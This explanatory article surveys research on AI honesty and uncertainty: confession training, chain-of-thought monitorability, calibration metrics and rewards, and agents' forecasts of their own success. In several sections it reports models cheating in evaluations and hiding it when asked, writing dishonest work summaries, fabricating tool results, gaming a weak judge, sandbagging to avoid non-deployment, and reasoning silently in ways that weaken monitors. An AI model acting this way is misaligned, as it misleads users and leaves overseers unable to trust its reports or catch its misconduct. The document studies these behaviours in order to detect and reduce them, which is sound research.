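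Some measurements come from system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic gave its models requests that needed a tool they did not have. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results, earlier models frequently made up a command and its result, as if a database had replied. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided this in 26.0% of cases, compared with 84.8% for the newer Claude Mythos Preview, which instead explained that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

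Models' summaries of their coding work have also become more honest. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures, which show that 4.6% of summaries from its June 2026 model were dishonest, compared with 65.2% from the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates come from particular sets of test prompts, so they do not give the chance that an ordinary user will receive a false report.

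Misleading reports also occur in daily use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes six recurring kinds of failure that Anthropic found in 886 internal Mythos 5 sessions. They include skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested whether agents disclose their shortcuts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes security exercises in which a model had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI counted a run as attempted cheating if the model broke the rules or went outside the task to reach the goal, for example by searching the internet for the solution.

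Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs for each model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

An AI monitor identified the attempts and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than others. AISI concludes that how developers train a model strongly influences this behaviour.

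When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently mention the attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Sometimes they acknowledged it but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks could reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

A denial from such a model is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 12 of every 100 runs, reports 5 of them when asked, and never reports one that did not happen. Of the 95 runs with no reported shortcut, 7 still contain one, so a denial lowers the risk from 12% to about 7.4%. An admission is much stronger evidence, because in this example it is always true.

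### Rewarding honest confessions

A model may hide a shortcut partly because ordinary training combines many aims into one reward, so an answer that looks complete can score better than one that discloses a failure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a method that rewards honesty separately.

After answering, the model is instructed to write a confession, a report that lists all the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. (It describes uncertainties in words. Training a model to state accurate probabilities is a separate problem.) A second model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that exploited a flaw in a test keeps any reward it got for doing so and can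 get more by reporting it.

The judge can make mistakes, and a model could in principle learn to exploit them. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that honesty will still earn more reward. Suppose a model faces a hard programming task. A genuine attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. The model then has to write a confession. If a false denial also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, admitting the trick earns more reward on average as long as the judge recognises a true admission more than half of the time. This should be easy for the judge, because the model can point to the trick in its own code.

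The argument depends on those probabilities. If a false denial succeeded 95% of the time and the judge recognised only 90% of true admissions, the training would reward the denial. Confessions are therefore most promising for misconduct that is easy to demonstrate once the model has pointed it out.

OpenAI tested the idea with a weak judge. A model had to write text in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge became worse at noticing when answers broke the rule. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate and eventually disclosed nearly all the failures.

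### How often confessions fail

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in half of all cases, about 9% of its misconduct went unreported, but if it misbehaved in only a fifth, 22% did. To judge how far to trust a confession that reports no misconduct, a user needs to know the share of misconduct that goes unreported.

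Almost all of the missed confessions occurred when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its own mistake. A confession would therefore be unlikely to list the invoice agent's double payments as a failure, because the agent had filed the corrected copies as new charges and treated each payment as settling a different bill. The list of judgement calls is more likely to reveal the error. If it included "treated six corrected copies as separate charges", the bookkeeper would know to check those copies.

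In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after an improved round of training. When the model had misbehaved, its confessions were much more likely after training to identify the behaviour as a failure to follow an instruction. Before training, they had often expressed doubt about whether it had happened. Most confessions were accurate even before training when the model had behaved well.

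Results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model learned from the prompt that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the confession disclosed the wrong answers but not the reason for them. That would be enough to stop a user from relying on the answers, but a developer looking for dangerous motives would most need to know the reason.

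Unlike the prover–verifier game, confession training does not need a set of known correct verdicts, so developers can use it across many kinds of task. It does not prevent misconduct, and OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. AISI later found that models often failed to disclose their cheating, but it did not say in its post whether any of those models had received confession training, so the finding is not a direct test of the method. It does show that developers cannot assume a model will answer honestly just because they ask it to.

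### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This reasoning can reveal a guess or shortcut that the final report leaves out. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

This evidence is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's misconduct are weakening, some faster than they expected. One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes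 without writing out any working, while earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the cause to how developers build models. Models with better initial training, and some with changed architectures, can reason further without writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. Measures of these two abilities are imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch misconduct, but the findings are consistent with AISI's results.

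Confessions might remain useful if written reasoning becomes less informative, because OpenAI found that they worked even when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer. But they can't yet fully replace written reasoning. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor did worse with confessions than with written reasoning, although some of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which confessions are not designed to report. A confession also follows a fixed list of instructions and objectives, so it may omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about, while free-form reasoning can sometimes reveal one by accident.

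## How is a model's uncertainty estimated and trained?

A model's confidence is its estimate of the probability that it is right. If an agent gave its confidence for each of 57 payments, a bookkeeper could use those numbers to decide which payments to check first and where to stop. A confession can describe the agent's doubts in words, but it doesn't give the bookkeeper a way to make those decisions.

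### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other. The table shows three invented scores for ten payments, six of which are right.

| Payments | Outcome | Score A | Score B | Score C |
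|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Right | 60% | 95% | 80% |
| 5–6 | Right | 60% | 95% | 40% |
| 7 | Wrong | 60% | 85% | 80% |
| 8–10 | Wrong | 60% | 85% | 40% |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, because six of the ten payments at 60% are right, but it doesn't help in choosing which ones to check. Score B ranks every right payment above every wrong one but is poorly calibrated, because none of the payments at 85% is right. Score C is calibrated, because four of the five payments at 80% and two of the five at 40% are right. It also partly separates right payments from wrong ones.

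Which property matters more depends on how the user decides what to check. A bookkeeper with time for four checks should use Score B, because the four lowest-scored payments contain all four errors. But a bookkeeper might instead check a payment only when the check is expected to save more time than it takes. With the earlier figures (a 15-minute check that finds half of all errors and saves 200 minutes for each one found), the chance of error must be above 15%. Score B never puts it that high, so a bookkeeper using Score B this way would check nothing.

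Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b of the N predictions fall in bin b, accuracy_b is the share of those that are right, and confidence_b is their average confidence. For Score B, the ECE is 0.6 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.37. The result depends on the bins. A single bin from 80% to 100% would have an average confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.6, so the ECE of the same predictions would be 0.31. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that such choices can change which method ranks best.

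The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence q and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower values are better, and a good result requires both calibration and discrimination. Score C is best at 0.20, followed by Score A at 0.24 and Score B at 0.29.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Score A gets 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Score B gets a perfect 1. Score C has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong payment. The right one has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving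 them all would leave it unchanged.

### Where a confidence score can come from

The easiest way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it how confident it is. This needs no special access and adds only a few words to the answer, but the stated confidence is usually too high. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from more than one document. The model answered 26% of them correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.64. The larger GPT-5-mini answered 62% correctly, with an ECE of 0.12. Stated confidence is unreliable partly because it may reflect a style of talking the model picked up in training more than what the model knows.

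Token probabilities are a second source of uncertainty estimates. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability, so a program can average the probabilities of the tokens in an answer without running the model again. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most of the strongest models do not consistently make these probabilities available. The probabilities also depend on wording, not only content, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability although they mean the same thing. A model that reasons before it answers has usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the answer's tokens get a high probability even if the reasoning was wrong.

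The third approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by meaning instead of wording. Suppose a model gives five answers to the question of where a supplier is based: "Leeds", "It's Leeds", "In Leeds, England", "Bradford" and "York". A second model groups answers that imply each other, which leaves three meanings with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In its simplest form, the semantic entropy is

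H = −Σ p × log₂ p = 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.37 bits

where p is the share of each meaning. If all five answers had meant Leeds, the entropy would be 0. A method that compared only the wording would have found five different answers in both cases.

Measuring agreement between answers doesn't require access to the model's internals, but each extra answer takes about as much compute as the first. It also misses any mistake the model makes consistently. If the invoice agent treats a corrected copy as a new charge in all five attempts, the semantic entropy is 0 even though the payment is wrong.

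A probe is a small classifier that estimates whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while processing the text. Researchers train it on answers they have marked as right or wrong. A probe runs quickly, but it requires access to the network and marked answers, and it may learn patterns that hold only for the kind of question it was trained on.

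### How the estimators compare

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output, not token probabilities or probes. They tested the methods on four models, using 500 questions from each of four datasets. The table gives averages for some of the methods on the three datasets with open-ended questions.

| Method | Repeated samples | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt expressed in words, converted to a number | None | 0.70 | 0.25 |
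| One stated number | None | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Stated numbers for several candidate answers | None | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Agreement between the answer and the samples | 5 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Stated numbers for several candidates, averaged | 5 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

The multi-candidate methods ask the model to divide 100% among possible answers and "None of the above". This makes the model consider alternatives, and it improved calibration without repeated sampling. Averaging the percentages over five samples improved calibration further, and worked better than agreement alone. The comparison with agreement is inexact because averaging can also change the model's final answer. The ECE figures for semantic entropy and agreement depend partly on how the researchers converted those scores to probabilities.

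Extra samples can make calibration worse on easy questions. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of one dataset correctly, and its single stated confidence had an ECE of 0.01. Averaging over five samples raised the ECE to 0.11. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few stray answers pull the average confidence down when the model is nearly always right.

No method of estimating uncertainty did best in every test. In one test in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 and stated probability 0.58. In another, they scored 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, so neither was much use. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that semantic entropy generally beat token probabilities in models that process audio, but the ranking was less stable on tests of trustworthiness. For models that process images, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language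 Models* (2026) found that stated confidence was close to chance at ranking long answers. Methods based on repeated samples did best there, but they took up to 11 times as much computation.

All these results concern single answers. On whole agent runs, Oh and colleagues found that token probabilities and stated confidence often predicted success little better than chance.

### Doubt that more information would remove

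The invoice agent can have the same confidence in two payments for different reasons. It may be unsure whether a corrected copy replaces an earlier bill, which the ledger would show. It may also be unsure whether a supplier will deliver on time next month, which no document can settle today. Researchers call the first kind epistemic uncertainty, because it comes from missing knowledge, and the second aleatoric uncertainty, because it comes from chance or ambiguity in the task itself.

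In theory, comparing the predictions of several models can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the models' average prediction, is the average uncertainty within each model plus the disagreement between them. If two models each give a late delivery a 50% chance, the total is 1 bit, all of it within the models. If one model gives 0% and the other 100%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is disagreement, which more evidence could resolve.

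A user normally has only one model, so there is no disagreement between models to measure. The formula then treats all uncertainty as chance, even when the model lacks a fact. Lin and colleagues describe several substitutes, including probes that can distinguish questions with no answer from questions a larger model could answer. Repeated sampling mixes uncertainty due to chance with uncertainty due to missing knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a supplier that delivered late might give five different names, all correct. Semantic entropy would be high even though the model has the relevant facts.

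The two kinds of uncertainty call for different actions. An agent has reason to search when it lacks knowledge, and to ask the user what they meant when a request is ambiguous. Tools make the two kinds harder to tell apart. A wrong reply from an unreliable database looks like chance at that moment, but the agent can query it again or check another source. The agent can't tell from a single confidence of 60% which of these actions would help.

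### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score even when p is tiny. A model that guesses strangers' birthdays will be right about once in 365 attempts, so it will eventually outscore a model that always answers "I don't know".

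In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep stating plausible falsehoods partly because tests reward guessing. Developers choose and tune models by their test scores, so they favour models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scored no better than a wrong answer. They also asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

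Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner wants the model to have before it answers. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above 0 when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the 2 in the 2025 paper is a misprint). A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, but at 70% it should not, because the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

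*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested this on four leading models of 2025 with 4,326 short factual questions. It also tested a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this method lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who cares about the score would leave it out. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for errors, the method raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

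Stating the penalty alone did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a test with a stated threshold is less like ordinary use.

### A reward for truthful confidence

A penalty for errors teaches a model when to answer, but a user who sets their own threshold needs the number itself. Developers can train for it with the Brier score. Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q. The expected squared error is

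p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest, at zero, when q = p, so a model minimizes its expected error by stating its true chance of being right. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time has an expected error of 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

On its own, this reward has a loophole. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has a squared error of 0, which is perfect. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add the usual point for a right answer:

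reward = y − (q − y)²

When a model states its true confidence p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, 0.16 for one with a 40% chance, and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence.

Giving the squared error too much weight can make it worthwhile for a model to fail on purpose. If the squared error counts double, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. On a question the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly, an honest attempt would earn −0.12 on average, less than a deliberate failure. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the reward avoids this loophole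 only if the squared error counts no more than the point for a right answer. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty, another common way to score forecasts, reopens the loophole. The paper also reports that models exploited it on practical datasets when the reward allowed it.

This reward and the penalty for errors are closely related. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) considers a program that submits the model's answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold t. A right answer then scores 1 − t and a wrong one −t, which is Kalai's scheme multiplied by 1 − t. Adding up the scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives q·y − q²/2, exactly half the reward of Damani and colleagues. Training on their reward is thus like preparing a model for every threshold a user might choose.

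### What calibration training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For each question, they removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer it, so some questions lacked enough evidence. The table compares this model's confidence scores with those of a copy trained only to answer correctly. The columns for other tasks show averages across six datasets that neither model was trained on.

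| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training: token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training: probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary training: second model as classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward: stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

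The calibration reward cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy barely changed. The table also shows the contrast between Scores A and B in real results. Token probabilities ranked HotpotQA answers best but had an ECE of 0.36, while the probe had an ECE of 0.10 but barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

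The trained model also writes an analysis of its own uncertainty before it states a number. Removing this analysis raised the ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.09, and asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. The better confidence estimates also helped when the model answered a question several times, because weighting each answer by its confidence gave better accuracy than a simple majority vote.

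On other tasks, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy averaged 21 percentage points. That is too large for a user to take the stated number at face value, though ordinary training had made calibration on these tasks worse than it was before any training. Damani and colleagues also found that their model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

Others have had trouble getting the method to work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports attempts with a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter model. Over 437 training steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, so the failure does not refute the method. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests a likely cause, which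 is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only the confidence values a model already produces. If a model almost always states 0.9 or more, training has few examples of 0.4 to reinforce.

One way around this is to train the model directly on better confidence estimates. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe estimates the chance that each answer is right, and the model learns to state that estimate. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 on the kind of question used in training. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps reinforcement learning but has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) moves from a single answer with one confidence score towards a distribution over several answers.

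Developers can also choose whether a model errs towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that penalise overconfidence more and others that penalise underconfidence more, and models trained on them tended to err in the direction that was penalised less. For the invoice agent, some underconfidence would be reasonable, because an unnecessary check takes 15 minutes and a missed double payment takes 200.

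### Recalibration after training

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still correct its numbers. Platt scaling, a method from 1999, takes a sample of answers already marked as right or wrong and fits an S-shaped curve that converts each raw score s into a probability:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

Fitting sets a and b so that the new confidences match the marked answers as closely as possible. When the raw score is a stated confidence q, a common choice for s is its log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)).

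Suppose the invoice agent had stated 95% for every payment to which Score C gives 80%, and 85% for every payment to which it gives 40%. The ECE would be 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.30. Platt scaling with fitted values a = 1.48 and b = −2.97 turns 95% into 80% and 85% into 40%, and the ECE falls to 0 on these ten payments. The AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order of the payments doesn't change. As long as a is positive, a higher raw score becomes a higher probability.

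Recalibration therefore cannot fix a score like A. The curve moves all ten payments from 60% to the same new number, so the bookkeeper still does not know which to check. Recalibration is much better suited to a score that ranks well but has the wrong scale, such as the token probabilities in Damani's table.

The correction also holds only for work that resembles the marked sample. The second model in that table was trained on marked HotpotQA answers, and its ECE rose from 0.07 on HotpotQA to 0.24 on other tasks. Conformal prediction, which uses a marked sample to guarantee a chosen error rate, depends on a similar assumption.

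To improve the ranking, a designer has to add information that the raw score lacks. Suppose the agent states 85% for nearly every payment, but past records show it is right 95% of the time with established suppliers and 60% with new ones. A separate curve for each group would put payments to new suppliers at the top of the bookkeeper's list, because it would take into account whether the supplier is new, which a single curve for all payments could not do.

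## Can an agent tell when its own task has failed?

Most methods of estimating confidence assess one answer at a time. Someone who gives an agent a long task needs an estimate for the whole run, which the estimates for separate steps don't provide.

### From steps to runs

Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores for each step do not determine how often an agent completes its task. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, gets each one right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence at every step, and any error ruins the task. If its errors are independent, it completes about 36% of its runs (0.95²⁰). If each run goes wrong at every step or at none, it completes 95%. If every run contains exactly one error, equally often at each step, it completes none.

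For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the chance that both succeed as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. At 95% per step, the result is 90.25% when ρ is 0 and 95% when ρ is 1. Confidence in single steps contains no information about ρ.

The invoice agent decided once how to treat corrected copies, and that decision made all six payments right or wrong together. If it had a well-calibrated 90% confidence in each payment, the chance that all six were right would also be 90%. Multiplying the six scores would wrongly give 53%.

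Lin and colleagues measured links between an agent's errors in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent does chores. A built-in planner checks whether each step took the agent further from its goal. For one small model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicts that 49% of runs would get that far without an error. The actual figure was 62%, so errors tended to cluster in the same runs.

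Multiplying step scores also compounds overconfidence. In chains of four questions, step scores with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16–0.20 produced whole-chain scores with an ECE of 0.36–0.53. Multiplying the scores also assumes that an agent can never repair a failed step, but many agents can.

A designer can instead ask the agent at each step to estimate the probability that the run will eventually succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses this approach because long tasks often have several valid routes, so it may be unclear whether a single step was correct.

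### Forecasts during a run

Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) to score such forecasts. A checkpoint is a point in the run, such as the end of a step, where the agent gives a forecast. The metric pools the forecasts from every checkpoint of every run and applies the usual ECE formula. It compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of that bin's forecasts that came from runs that eventually succeeded.

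Pooling forecasts from different steps can hide opposite errors. Suppose an agent forecasts a 60% chance of success at the first step of 100 runs, and 80 of them succeed. It makes the same forecast at the thirtieth step of another 100 runs, and 40 succeed. In total, 120 of the 200 runs succeed, which is 60%, so the TC-ECE is 0 even though the forecasts were 20 points too low at the first step and 20 points too high at the thirtieth.

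Lin and colleagues found this kind of drift in real runs. The table shows the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. It also compares the forecasts with a baseline that uses only the current step number.

| Model and task | Early gap | Late gap | Did forecasts rank runs better than the step number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 | Slightly, perhaps by chance |
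| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 | No |

For the first model, a single recalibration curve cut the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A user who looked only at the pooled figure would miss this remaining overconfidence.

In ALFWorld, the step number predicted the outcome with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both models, because successful runs finish early while failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit. The forecasts scored 0.53 for Qwen and 0.29 for Llama. Llama's score is below chance, so it tended to be more confident in runs that failed. These results come mostly from small open models. The Gemini runs were short, and only 13 of their forecasts counted as late.

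Agents may become overconfident late in a task partly because their forecasts follow their own reports of progress. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks in simulated environments. A model's confidence in success usually rose after it reported progress, even when the report was false, though it rose less after false reports. Agents that run experiments can build on false progress in the same way. In one set of tasks in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that was not real.

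Errors often come early. In ALFWorld, the first error came on average 35% of the way through a run for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and both models' stated confidence in the action that caused it was about 85%. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error. But at most one run in ten succeeded, because recovering used up too many of its 50 steps.

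The agent may already have the evidence it needs to notice such an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

### Before, during and after a coding task

Judging finished work might be easier than predicting how a run will end. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task. A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read files but not change them or run the tests.

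Before the work, this estimating agent had the task description and the existing code. During the work, it had the record of the run at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it had the finished patch (the proposed code change). In a variant of the last stage, it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

The table shows the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
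|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. The benchmark used tests to judge the patches, and if some of those tests reject correct patches, as many in SWE-bench Verified did, the true gaps between estimated and actual success are smaller. But flawed tests would have to be extremely common to explain a gap of 55 points.

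The models' predictions were unreliable even when they agreed. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. In a smaller test, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches above Gemini's, so the models did not simply favour their own work.

Confidence fell during the run. Claude's average estimate went from 58% at the first checkpoint to 37% and then 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 63% and then 47%. This is weak evidence of growing awareness of trouble, because confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and the average estimates for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs. The instructions at this stage included questions about signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt regardless of what the record contained.

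The estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, although the estimating agent had seen less. One task was to add a dark-mode option to qutebrowser, a web browser. Beforehand, the agent gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, which was not knowing the exact setting name that the browser engine expected. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82% because the "logic seems sound", but the patch failed. People in the Microsoft studies made a similar mistake when they accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed logical.

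The difference in ranking could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. Each model solved only 22 to 35 of the 100 tasks, so there were few successes to compare with the failures. The overconfidence is much better established than the advantage of judging early.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Telling the agent to look for bugs sometimes exposed a real defect. One patch for the Open Library website added an identifier to the fields that the site fetches from its search index. In an ordinary review, the agent gave the patch an 85% chance of being right. When told to look for bugs, it followed the data further and noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response. It then gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail. Bug-finding reviews took about twice as many steps as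 ordinary ones and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But ECE can improve even if the reviewer notices no more errors. When only 35% of patches are right and the average estimate is 73%, lowering every estimate by the same amount brings the average closer to the actual success rate without identifying which patches are wrong.

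The bug search lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points on correct patches and 12 points on incorrect ones, and it did not improve the model's AUROC. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, far better than the bug search achieved. Even an ECE that low is little evidence that the reviewer can tell correct patches from incorrect ones, because a constant forecast of 35% would have had an ECE of 0. For a model whose patches were usually correct, the same downward shift could make calibration worse.

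The bug search may have helped the other two models tell wrong patches from right ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on wrong patches and 5 on right ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The gap between wrong and right patches isn't statistically significant for either model, so a larger study could find that the search helps them no more than it helped GPT.

### Newer models

The three models are now several releases old, and more recent studies have different designs. *rTaste* (2026) had models design experiments and forecast whether a stated result would occur. Muse Spark 1.3 and three models from OpenAI's GPT-6 family gave probabilities that were too high on average, but Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. Not all recent models are overconfident, at least when they forecast experimental results rather than their own success at a task.

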